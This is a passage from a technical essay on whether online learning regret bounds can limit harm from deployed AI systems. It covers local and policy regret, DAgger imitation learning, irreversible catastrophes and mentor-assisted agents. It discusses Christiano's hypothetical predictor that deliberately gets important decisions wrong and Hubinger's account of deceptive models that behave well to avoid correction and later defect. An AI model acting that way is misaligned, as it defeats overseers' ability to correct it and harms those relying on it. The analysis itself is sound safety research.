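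This example alone isn't a strong objection, because any fixed weight has a total loss of zero on this sequence, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero too. But suppose a different learner faces the same losses, and is at −1 whenever the loss is −θ and at 1 whenever the loss is θ. It loses 1 at every step, so its ordinary regret is 1,000,000, while its local regret is still 0.005. Time-smoothed gradient descent wouldn't behave like this, but a low local regret doesn't rule out such behavior.

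Local regret evaluates θₜ on the average of the last w losses, whereas harm depends on the loss at step t. Hazan and colleagues note that their bound gives small gradients on the current loss only if that loss is close to the recent average.

Hallak proposes dropping the window and summing the lengths of the projected gradients of the current losses, without squaring them. For convex losses, he proves that dynamic regret is at most a constant times this sum. The bound would not hold if the lengths were squared. For example, if the loss is always 0.001θ and the learner stays at 0, its total loss over a million steps is 1,000 higher than it would have been at −1. The gradient lengths also sum to 1,000, but their squares sum to 1.

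The new measure is much harder to keep low. Suppose an adversary sees the learner's weight before it chooses the loss, and plays θ if the weight is at least zero and −θ otherwise. The slope then always pushes the weight toward the farther end. As long as η is at most 1, the projected gradient has length 1 at every step, so the sum equals T whatever the learner does. Hallak proves a general version of this result and concludes that the sum can be sublinear only if the losses change slowly. (Online gradient descent, by contrast, would have an ordinary regret of at most 2,000 on a million losses of this kind.)

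He measures change by a budget V(T). For each pair of consecutive losses, he finds the largest difference between their gradients at any allowed weights, and V(T) is the sum of these differences. If V(T) is sublinear, two methods keep his measure sublinear too. One takes gradient steps on each new loss until its projected gradient is below a tolerance, and the other takes a single step per loss. Suppose the loss changes only 100 times, each time reversing a slope of 1, so V(T) is 200. With a weight between −1 and 1, M = β = 1, η = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.001, the bounds on his measure after a million losses are about 1,200 for the first method and 57,000 for the second. But the first method may need up to 16 million gradient steps per loss.

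A deployed system would often exceed any such budget. If each loss comes from a single request, consecutive losses can have very different gradients even when the mix of requests never changes, and V(T) then grows in proportion to T. Averaging each loss over many requests would reduce the variation but delay every update.

Hallak's measure doesn't solve the problem with the sigmoid policy. The loss there never changes, so V(T) is zero, and at θ = 20 the slopes add up to only 0.002 over a million steps. His bound on dynamic regret requires convexity, but the converse does not. If dynamic regret is low, so is the sum of the squared projected gradients of the current losses. Small gradients are therefore necessary for staying close to the best loss at each step, but they aren't sufficient when the losses are non-convex.

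### Variants

Several variants relax the theorem's assumptions. One by Hazan and colleagues allows noisy gradients, though not limits on the weights. It takes only one step per decision, using fresh gradient estimates for the last w losses. Its expected local regret is at most (8βM + s²)T/w, where s² is the variance of each estimate. With all the constants equal to 1, that is 90,000 in the running example, a hundred times the bound for the original algorithm. This variant is the closest to practice, because developers often mix stored past examples into training (experience replay).

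A second variant uses second derivatives to leave stationary points where the loss curves downward. The earlier network with two weights and output ab has such a point at (0, 0), which this algorithm would escape. But it wouldn't help the sigmoid policy at θ = 20, where the second derivative is only about −2 × 10⁻⁹, or the stuck rectifier, where the loss is completely flat.

*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Non-Convex Learning via a Proximal-Gradient Approach* (Hallak, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) replaces the projection with a proximal step, which can also handle a penalty on the weights, such as the sum of their absolute values. The method allows noise, limits and penalties together and keeps the T/w² rate. The bound improves when each loss resembles the one w steps earlier, so a service with a daily cycle could benefit from a one-day window.

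They also claim that the total number of steps on exact gradients is of order w², however large T is. This can't be right. If the loss switches between −θ and θ every w steps, the algorithm has to move the weight from one end of its range to the other after each switch, so the number of gradient steps must keep growing with T.

The bound in Ji, Pang and Xu (2026), *Online Optimization of Difference-of-Convex Compositions with Smooth Mappings*, grows with T, at order w² + Tw. The paper extends the analysis to some losses with kinks and to non-convex sets of allowed weights. Each inner step solves a convex problem. The loss may have kinks where its slope jumps up, but not where it jumps down, so the rectifier example is still excluded.

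Ordinary regret bounds can also imply that gradients become small. In *Optimizing the Preconditioner* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026), an online convex learner chooses a matrix that rescales the gradients while a second algorithm trains on a fixed non-convex loss. Over T steps, the average squared gradient is at most a term of order 1/√T plus a multiple of the learner's average regret against leaving the gradients unscaled. If the noise variance, the smoothness constant and the initial distance from the minimum loss are all 1, and the learner has no regret, the bound after a million steps is about 0.1. For network training, the convex regret bound therefore implies only that gradients become small on a fixed loss.

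### When a small gradient means a low loss

A small gradient guarantees a low loss if the gradient can vanish only where the loss is at its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality makes this precise. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, at all weights,

‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ(F(θ) − F*),

where F* is the lowest possible value of F. If every windowed average satisfied the inequality with μ = 0.1 and the weights had no limits, a local regret of 900 after a million steps would put the average gap between Fₜ(θₜ) and its minimum at 0.009 or less. The sigmoid policy at θ = 20 would need a μ of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ or smaller.

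The inequality is sufficient but not necessary. For the sigmoid policy, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^θ), which has a slope of exactly p. No fixed μ works for this loss, because the ratio of the squared slope to the loss approaches zero as p does. But a slope of 0.01 means that the policy does harm only 1% of the time.

Neural networks don't satisfy the PL inequality everywhere. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a ten-year retrospective on the condition, explains that standard training objectives for networks are not invex, meaning that some of their stationary points are not global minima. The stuck rectifier and the point (0, 0) in the two-weight network are two such points. The paper also notes that the inequality is hard to verify and has no known simple test.

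Networks can satisfy it in a limited region. For squared error, let r be the list of errors on the w inputs in the window, so that F = ‖r‖²/(2w). Let Q be the neural tangent kernel matrix for those inputs, computed at the current weights. Then

‖∇F‖² = rᵀQr/w² ≥ λ‖r‖²/w² = (2λ/w)F,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. If λ stays positive throughout a region that contains weights with zero error, the inequality holds there with μ = 2λ/w. This requires the network to be able to adjust its output on each input independently of the others.

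*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) cites a proof that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the inequality in a ball around their random starting weights, and applies it to a fixed dataset in which no two inputs are parallel. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) covers networks of ordinary width, but only in a region where their kernel meets a certain condition. It also describes earlier results that apply only once the loss has fallen below a threshold, and others that guarantee convergence only with some positive probability.

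Another approach, used in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025), is to track the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss during training. The paper also warns that training can get stuck in local minima that don't fit the data. None of these results shows that a deployed network satisfies the inequality, because its weights have usually moved far from their random starting values and new inputs keep changing the loss.

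Even if it did, the inequality would limit the average loss over the window, while harm depends on the newest loss, which makes up only 1/w of that average. Suppose losses are never negative and some weights fit the whole window perfectly. The loss at step t is then at most w times Fₜ(θₜ), and combining this with the bound on the gradient gives

ℓₜ(θₜ) ≤ (δ + 2L)²/(μw).

With L = δ = 1, μ = 0.1 and w = 10,000, no single decision could have a loss above 0.009, and total loss over a million steps would be at most 9,000, which would be a real limit on harm. But if an unfamiliar input ever caused a loss of 1, μ for that window could be at most 9/w, or 0.0009. So assuming that μ stays at 0.1 means assuming that no new input will cause much harm.

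The formula for squared error has the same problem. Since μ = 2λ/w, a longer window makes μ smaller, and the bound on each loss becomes (δ + 2L)²/(2λ), which doesn't depend on w. If the output gradients have length 1, λ is at most 1, so with L = δ = 1 the bound is at least 4.5, even though errors of at most 1 already keep the loss from exceeding 0.5.

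## Inputs and losses that respond to the policy

Every bound so far compares the learner with other policies on the inputs and losses that occurred. In deployment, these inputs and losses depend partly on what the system did. If an assistant gives bad advice, users come back with the problems it created, and some of those problems may be hard for any policy. The comparator is then evaluated on the same hard requests, even if its own advice would never have led to them.

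An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of inputs and losses in advance, while an adaptive adversary may react to the learner's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define an intermediate case, an adversary with memory m, whose losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. Adding a loss whenever the learner switches actions, for example, requires a memory of 1.

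### Which proofs still hold

The proof for online gradient descent uses the gradient of each loss at the current weights and doesn't depend on how the adversary chose that loss. For convex losses, regret is therefore still at most DG√T when the adversary is adaptive. Adaptivity gives no advantage against a deterministic learner, because an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out its actions in advance and choose the whole sequence of inputs and losses before the first round. The bounds for Halving and for time-smoothed gradient descent hold against adaptive adversaries for the same reason.

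A randomized learner's regret bound may not hold when losses depend on its random choices. Hedge's proof allows a loss to depend on the learner's earlier random choices, but not on its current one. Arora and colleagues list several algorithms whose bounds hold against adaptive adversaries, including Exp3 and Flaxman and colleagues' version of gradient descent. They also use an algorithm for linear losses with a better rate, but its bound covers only oblivious adversaries.

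These bounds still hold, but their meaning changes. ℓₜ(u) is now the loss that policy u would have incurred at step t after the learner had taken all the earlier actions. The learner's total loss still equals the comparator's loss plus regret, but the learner can now raise the comparator's loss. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can therefore achieve low regret either by reducing its own loss or by increasing its competitors' losses. If some action always causes every action in the next round to have a loss of 1, a learner that keeps repeating it has almost no regret.

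### Policy regret

Policy regret compares the learner's total loss with the total loss the comparator would have incurred if it had acted from the start. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals standard regret.

In the standard example of the difference between ordinary regret and policy regret, the learner's first action determines every later loss. The first loss is always 0, and each later loss is 1 if the first action was A and 0 if it was B. A learner that starts with A has a total loss of 9,999 over 10,000 steps. Its ordinary regret is zero because every comparator gets the same losses. But a policy that always chose B would have lost nothing, so the learner's policy regret is 9,999.

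Arora and colleagues use this example to prove that no learner, even one that chooses at random, can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. With ten actions, the adversary can set every later loss to 1 unless the learner starts with the action it was least likely to choose. The learner's expected policy regret is then at least 0.9(T − 1).

The failure can also build up over many steps. In another of their examples, the adversary copies Exp3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 gives it. When Exp3 favors an action, that action's loss rises, so Exp3 shifts probability away from it. Its probabilities approach a uniform distribution, so with ten actions it loses about 0.1 per step indefinitely. The total loss from always choosing the same action would have grown more slowly than T.

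When the adversary's memory is bounded, they show how to convert any algorithm with an ordinary regret bound R(J) after J steps. The converted algorithm repeats each action for τ steps and then updates once, on the average loss. After the first m steps of a batch, the adversary's reactions no longer depend on earlier batches, so a comparator that always takes one action is scored on the losses it would really have caused. Policy regret is at most

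τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

If R(J) = √J, m = 1 and T is a million, a batch of 100 steps gives a bound of about 20,000, compared to 1,000 for ordinary regret. In general, batching turns a √T rate, such as Exp3's, into T^(2/3), and the T^(3/4) rate of Flaxman and colleagues' algorithm into T^(4/5). Dekel and others later proved that no algorithm that sees only its own loss can improve on T^(2/3) in general (reported in Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, 2018).

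For a deployed system, the batches can be very long. Suppose requests depend on the last 10,000 answers, and R(J) is again √J. With the best batch size, the bound on average policy regret falls to 0.01 only after about 68 billion decisions, and developers must keep the policy fixed for about three million decisions at a time. This conflicts with the usual advice to correct a policy as quickly as possible. Some effects, such as a user's loss of trust or a flaw in code that many other programs copy, may also have no fixed memory.

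### When lower regret means more harm

Reducing ordinary regret can increase total loss. In an example from Arora and colleagues' 2018 paper, restated here with losses, each action's loss depends on the previous two actions. If those two were the same, repeating that action gives a loss of 0.5 and switching gives a loss of 0. If they were different, every action gives a loss of 1.

A learner that always chooses A loses about 5,000 in 10,000 steps. Its ordinary regret is also about 5,000, because B would have had zero loss at each step. A learner that alternates between A and B loses about 10,000, but its ordinary regret is close to zero, because no action would have done better at any step. The second learner is much better by ordinary regret, although it loses twice as much.

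The paper makes the stronger claim that on some sequences of losses, every learner with low regret of one kind must have high regret of the other. The example as described doesn't establish this. A learner that repeats A, A, B, B alternates between losses of 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. It does as well as always choosing A, and its ordinary regret is negative.

The paper also gives a more favorable result for games in which both sides use no-regret algorithms that change their behavior slowly. Each side's policy regret is then sublinear too, of order m√T with Hedge or Exp3 and a memory of m. Users who adjust gradually in their own interest might behave somewhat like these algorithms. But the comparator replaces only about the last m actions at each step, so the result doesn't cover reactions to a long history.

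### What U[t] requires of the feedback

Christiano considered this problem before his low-stakes argument, in *Online guarantees and AI control*, which describes an agent whose answer may influence the person who scores it. One possible guarantee treats the sequence of scoring functions as fixed. Another lets each scoring function depend on the agent's answer in that round and treats only that dependence as fixed. Christiano says the two require different algorithms, and he expects the first to be easier to achieve and more useful for AI control. However, both treat the inputs as fixed, so neither covers the case where an answer changes the next request.

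The low-stakes argument deals with later inputs through the loss. U[t] includes all later effects of an output, assuming the system is aligned from the next step on. In the first-action example, U[1] is 9,999 lower for A than for B, and later actions make no difference. Regret measured with U[t] is therefore 9,999, the same as policy regret. But ρ is also 9,999, so even with k = 1 the bound ρk√T is about a million, a hundred times the largest possible loss.

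In a milder case, a wrong answer does harm of 1 and leads the user to ask two more questions. Even an aligned system would do harm of 0.5 on each of those questions. Under U[t], the wrong answer's total harm is 2. A rater who judges only the answer records 1, so training on that rating would understate the harm by half.

Feedback can supply U[t] only if it reflects what would have happened if an *aligned* system had taken over after the output. Deployment records show what happened with the real system in control. Suppose a conversation has 100 steps and only the last output does harm, of size 1. If developers attribute to each output all the harm from that step onward, they record a total harm of 100.

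The direct solution is to let an expert take over and measure the outcome. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) describes this kind of feedback, which estimates how much worse an action is than the expert's if the expert acts from then on. This is practical in a simulator, but in deployment it requires an aligned system that can take over and stay in control until the output has had its full effect.

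Even then, the measurements would be noisy and late. The convex proof still holds with noisy gradients that are correct on average, but its bound grows in proportion to their typical size. If two outputs differ by 0.1 in U[t] while outcomes vary by 100 for unrelated reasons, the bound could be about a thousand times larger than with exact values. If the effects take 10,000 decisions to appear, the latency k is at least 10,000, and Christiano's bound falls below the worst case only after 100 million decisions.

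### DAgger

The best-known no-regret result for policies that affect their own inputs comes from imitation learning, in which a learner tries to copy an expert's actions. Instead of measuring U[t], the learner asks the expert what it would have done. The algorithm, from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

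The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a policy on recordings of the expert. If the policy errs, it may reach situations the expert never encountered, and because it wasn't trained on them, it is likely to err again. Suppose its error rate is ε on the expert's inputs and an episode lasts H steps. The policy has H chances to make a first error, and an early one can increase the total loss by up to about H, so the extra loss can grow as H²ε.

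DAgger works as follows:

1. The expert acts for some episodes, and the learner trains on its actions.
2. The learner acts for more episodes, and the expert labels every input it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The new examples join the old ones, and the learner trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for N rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

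In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a weak learner doesn't spend all its time in situations that a better one would avoid.

Each round is one step of online learning. A policy's loss in round i is the rate at which it disagrees with the expert, or an upper bound on that rate, on the inputs that the learner's current policy reached. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best fixed policy over all rounds, and γ_N the learner's average regret. Then the learner's average loss is at most ε_N + γ_N, so at least one of its policies has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the inputs that policy itself reaches. The best fixed policy's loss is still measured on inputs that the learner's policies reached, but here it serves only to bound the learner's own loss.

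The remaining step uses the chance of disagreement to bound the added cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues consider policies that hand control to the expert after one step, two steps and so on. Each extra step before the handover adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement. A policy with a loss of ε on its own inputs therefore has a total cost at most uHε higher than the expert's. This is the same cancellation as in Christiano's derivation, with the expert in place of the aligned model and u in place of ρ.

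For an episode of H = 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the cloning bound allows an extra cost of 10. If u = 5, the DAgger bound is 0.5, apart from the regret term. But the DAgger bound uses the error rate on the inputs that learners reach, while the cloning bound uses the rate on the expert's inputs. If the best policy in the class errs on 1% of the inputs that learners reach, the DAgger bound rises to 5. If a single error can ruin the rest of the episode, u is of order H and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning.

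Ross and colleagues' experiments show why the extra labels help. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A cloned policy often got stuck against one, and more recordings of the expert didn't help, because the expert was never in that position. DAgger collected labels in that position, and its policy learned to get free. In a racing game, DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while cloning did not improve with more data.

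These learners were linear. The theorem assumes either a strongly convex loss, which curves upward everywhere at some minimum rate, or some other guarantee of no regret. Networks trained by gradient descent have neither in general. For u = 5 and H = 100, the finite-sample version also requires on the order of 250,000 episodes and 25 million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Two further conditions matter for continued training in deployment. First, the policy's effects must end with the episode. If a conversation changes what the same user asks a week later, u has to include that effect, and in the extreme case the whole deployment is a single episode. Second, disagreement with the expert must be a reasonable measure of harm. Two aligned assistants would rarely write the same 100-word reply, so a count of exact disagreements would be close to the maximum even for a harmless policy.

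### Why a single policy may not be enough

DAgger needs a learner with low regret, which may not exist in this setting. Li and Zhang prove that if the learner must use one policy from a finite class of deterministic policies in each round, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if it chooses the policy at random.

The example has a starting room, a left room and a right room, and two policies, "always left" and "always right". The first action decides which side room the learner enters, and the learner stays there for the rest of the episode. Going left in the left room, or right in the right room, is a mistake that costs 1 per step. Each policy therefore leads the learner into the room where that policy is always wrong.

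With 100 steps per episode, either policy makes 99 errors per episode when it is in control. On the inputs that "always left" reaches, "always right" would have made none, and vice versa. Over 1,000 episodes, the learner's average losses per episode add up to 990, while the better of the two policies, scored on the same inputs, totals at most 495. Regret is therefore at least 495 and keeps growing at that rate. Yet neither policy would have done better if it had been in control from the start, so the learner's policy regret is zero.

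Hedge doesn't avoid this, because it picks a policy before the episode and the loss then depends on that pick. The learner can instead choose between the policies afresh at every *step*. If it chooses with equal probability, it still enters one of the side rooms, but it errs only half the time there, or about 49.5 times per episode. This mixing makes each round's loss linear in the mixing probabilities, so Hedge's usual rate of √(N ln B) holds for a class of B policies.

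A network that outputs action probabilities can also randomize at every step, so the theorem doesn't rule out low regret for networks. But it shows that the bound depends on how the learner combines policies, and gradient descent on the weights doesn't keep explicit mixing probabilities. Li and Zhang show that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee sublinear *dynamic* regret with such mixtures in general. This is a problem for Christiano's comparator, which changes from step to step.

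### Fewer labels, and larger networks

Recent theory has narrowed DAgger's advantage over cloning. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate a result by Foster and others that in general no interactive method can beat cloning for a given number of labeled *episodes*. The result assumes that the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class. The advantage returns if developers count labeled *inputs*. In Li and Zhang's variant of DAgger, the expert labels only one randomly chosen input per episode. After N labels, the extra cost is, with 95% probability, at most about

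μH(ln B + 6)/N,

where μ limits the cost of one error when the expert takes over, like u above.

With 1,000 policies, episodes of 1,000 steps and μ = 5, about 65,000 labels bring the extra cost below 1. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, the bound for cloning requires around seven million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the proof again relies on keeping a weight for every policy. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln B is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so the bound requires 5.5 × 10¹³ labels. In tests on four simulated robots, the new method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

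Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the idea to language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that fix software bugs. A 30-billion-parameter model served as the teacher. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, with the teacher's share falling over time, and the teacher labeled every turn. On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the results were:

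| Training method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores its tokens | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style training | 27.3% | 29.8% |

They also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's on inputs the student reached itself. With cloning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.13 as training continued. With DAgger-style training, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The theory predicts this pattern, though the theorem doesn't cover these networks. The paper reports success rates and divergence but not regret. Each task starts from a fresh copy of the software, so nothing the student breaks carries over to the next task.

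Low divergence from the teacher also limits harm only if the teacher does little harm. DAgger bounds how much worse the student performs than the expert, so the bound still allows whatever harm the expert does. Here the teacher was several times larger than its students. Developers who continue to train their most capable system would instead need labels from people or weaker models, on inputs that the system's own actions have produced.

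## Harm that is large in one step or cannot be undone

Nearly all the bounds so far assume a limit on the loss at a single step, or on its slope, and they grow in proportion to that limit. Hedge's bound holds for losses between 0 and 1. If losses can reach B, a developer can divide them by B, apply the theorem and multiply the result by B, which gives a regret bound of B√((T/2) ln N). With 1,000 policies and a million steps, that is about 1,860 times B. If the worst outcome has loss B, the bound allows the learner to cause about 1,860 more such outcomes than the comparator does, which may be acceptable for misfiled emails but not for the permanent loss of a hospital's records.

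Average regret doesn't show how losses are spread across steps. An average regret of 0.001 over a million steps could mean a loss of 0.001 at every step, or the maximum loss at 1,000 steps and none at the rest. The theorem doesn't restrict which steps those are.

Even under the most favorable assumptions, the bounds allow at least one disastrous mistake. When one of 1,000 policies is always right, Halving makes at most nine mistakes, but any of them could be the disaster. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner with no other information has to guess which action is which.

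Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes such cases, since ρ would then equal the whole value at stake and his bound would rule nothing out.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, explain that limiting rewards is one way to assume that every error is recoverable, because the learner can later make up for the loss from any single action. They remove the limit and study a system that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for acting changes only gradually between similar inputs, but it can fall without limit as inputs get further from what the system knows.

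They prove that any algorithm that always acts in the first round can then have infinite expected regret. For example, suppose that a tenth of inputs are more than 10 units from familiar ones, a hundredth are more than 100 units away, and so on, and that harm grows in proportion to distance. Each tenfold range of distances, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, then adds the same amount to the expected harm, so the total is infinite.

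### Errors saved for the decisions that matter

Even when losses are bounded, a predictor could make its errors where they do the most damage. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano imagines a predictor and assumes only that it does at least as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out. The data contain trivial details that look random to people but that the predictor can predict. Predicting these details correctly gives it an advantage over the human strategies, which can offset the losses from completely wrong answers when someone relies on it for important decisions. If the details outnumber the important decisions by enough, it can get every important decision wrong and still do at least as well overall.

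Suppose a human would guess half of 10,000 details correctly and get all of 1,000 important decisions right. The human makes 5,000 errors. A predictor that gets all the details right and all the decisions wrong makes 1,000 errors, so its regret against the human is −4,000.

Christiano calls this behavior very unnatural, and a trained network is unlikely to keep score in this way. But training on average loss can have a similar effect without any scorekeeping. An update that lowers the loss by 0.01 on 99.9% of requests and raises it by 5 on the remaining 0.1% lowers the average by about 0.005, so training favors it.

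Christiano proposes fixing this by building the comparators from the predictor itself. The class could contain every strategy that a human could carry out while consulting the predictor, or every linear predictor that uses the predictor's output as an extra input. In the example, a human who consults the predictor about the details and decides the rest alone makes no errors, so the predictor's regret against that strategy is 1,000. He calls this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

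The repair removes the predictor's credit, but the regret bound still allows some errors. If a theorem with Hedge's rate covered 1,000 comparators of this kind, regret over the 11,000 predictions would be at most about 195, so most of the 1,000 important decisions would have to be right. With a million details instead of 10,000, the bound would be about 1,860, and all the important decisions could be wrong again. Developers who can recognize the important decisions in advance could do better by running a separate copy of Hedge on only those, which would keep regret on them to at most 59, however many details there are.

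### An average and a single catastrophe

In an online discussion, a commenter suggested that a good regret bound makes a system immune to changes in its inputs. Christiano replied that the bound guarantees good performance on average over a long sequence. A system that developers train for a while and then deploy could still perform arbitrarily badly until they add corrective data, which will generally be impossible after a catastrophic failure.

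The commenter then argued more precisely that if total regret after T steps can't exceed roughly √T, and the learner has already reached that limit in training, it can add only about 1/√T per step after deployment, whatever inputs arrive. The limit is 1,000 after a million training steps and 1,414 after a million more, so the learner can add only about 414 over the second million.

Christiano agreed with the reasoning but said that "maxing out" regret in training is extremely infeasible. Developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. If the learner's regret after training is only 100, the bound permits another 1,314 over the next million steps. Even the 414 errors in the commenter's best case are far too many if each could be a catastrophe.

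Christiano wanted to use the average-case guarantee differently, to train a system that tests whether another model is robust. Failing on 10% of these tests is much less serious than failing catastrophically on 10% of a model's inputs. Developers can repeat the tests, and he hoped this would turn a guarantee about the average into one about the worst case.

A regret bound is better suited to testing, because a failed test does no harm by itself. But the bound doesn't make the failures independent. If one model in 10,000 is dangerous and the tester approves every model, its error rate is only 0.01%, and repeating the test on the dangerous model may give the same wrong answer. Christiano accepted that a tester could be wrong 1,000 times in a row. A guarantee would then take 1,001 runs, which he expected to be a tiny fraction of total training. Someone would also have to score those runs correctly.

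### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argues that online training is no less likely to produce a misaligned model than ordinary training for the same number of steps. He is concerned with models whose own goals happen to agree with the training objective on the inputs seen so far. He reasons that an online learner at any step is equivalent to a model that developers trained on the earlier steps and then deployed. The main difference is that developers usually isolate a model during ordinary training, so he considers online learning more dangerous. Developers can still correct the model afterward, but they can't undo the damage from an unrecoverable action.

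In the online protocol, the learner incurs each loss before it can learn from it. Suppose two policies give identical answers on a million inputs and differ only on the next, where one policy causes a disaster. Their losses on the first million inputs are the same, so no method that learns only from those losses can tell which policy is safe.

The other participant in the discussion accepted all this but was thinking of deceptive models, which behave well to avoid correction. Continued training can change such a model sooner than a human would shut it down, so the model may have less reason to act on its real goal. Hubinger agreed that this could make defection harder. But he didn't think a later defection was necessarily better, because an early one that people can recover from serves as a warning. He also expected a deceptive model to defect eventually, even if it had to gamble.

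The value of continued training depends on whether the agent can recover from its errors. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent could recover only when trees could grow back even after none were left.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that aims to avoid even a single catastrophe. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The objective is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of getting through the whole deployment without a catastrophe.

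Sublinear regret is far too weak a guarantee against catastrophe. If an agent has a 1/√T chance of catastrophe at every step and the mentor has none, the agent's ordinary regret is √T, the usual rate. Over 10,000 steps, that chance is 0.01 per step, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, with both products computed on the inputs the agent encounters. They require total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the planned number of steps T grows. A total regret of 0.01 means that the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe is about 1% lower than the mentor's. The number of questions the agent asks the mentor must also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

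The agent never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor may be imperfect, but Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have one who is almost always safe. They add that developers should perhaps avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new inputs. The assumption of *local generalization* provides this. Let μₜ(x, y) be the payoff of action y on input x, and π(x) the mentor's action. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

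|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

An action that the mentor chose for a similar input is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. In the paper's example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot. With L = 0.1 per millimeter, ignoring the larger spot would add at most 0.01 to the risk.

### Why a mentor is not enough

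Local generalization and a mentor aren't enough on their own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret grows without limit. This holds even when the inputs are independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs never change.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin flip decides which. The other action is equally safe at the section's edges but gets riskier toward the middle, as fast as L allows, with an average risk of L/(4f). Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin flips can be independent, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. In any section where it has never asked, the agent chooses the riskier action about half the time.

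Smaller sections make each error cheaper but leave more sections without an answer. The proof uses f = √(QT), where Q is the expected number of questions:

| Steps T | Questions Q | Sections f | Regret, with L = 1 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | about 1.1 | about 1 in 3 |
| 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | about 12 | about 4 in a million |

The mentor in this example never causes a catastrophe, but in the worst case, any agent that asks it for help at a sublinear rate becomes almost certain to cause one as T grows.

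### When asking for help works

The mentor in that proof could follow any pattern of safe actions, and the number of possible patterns grew with T. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by restricting the mentor's policy to a known class. The class must have either finite Littlestone dimension or, if the inputs are smooth, finite VC dimension.

Their algorithm works as follows at each step:

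1. A version of Hedge proposes an action. It runs on a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and it updates only when it asks the mentor, which it does at random with a small probability.
2. The agent looks for the nearest earlier input on which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and records the answer.

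Hedge limits how many errors the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much risk each error adds. Suppose a single number describes each input. If we leave out constants, logarithms and the dimension of the policy class, the agent makes about 100 errors over a million steps. Each adds at most about 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.01. Over a longer deployment, the agent makes more errors, but the developer sets a stricter distance limit. The limit on the risk from each error then falls faster than the number of errors rises, so the limit on the total risk falls too.

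This requires about 100,000 questions, one for every ten steps. If n numbers describe each input, regret falls only as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With the same omissions, and also ignoring a factor for how widely the inputs spread, the bounds are:

| Numbers per input, n | Regret at T = 10⁶ | Questions at T = 10⁶ | Steps for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
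| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 10⁴² |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 997,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰² |

With 1,000 numbers per input, the agent asks about almost every input, because it must ask at least once in each small region it visits. The number of such regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the space's dimension.

### Whether a deep network qualifies

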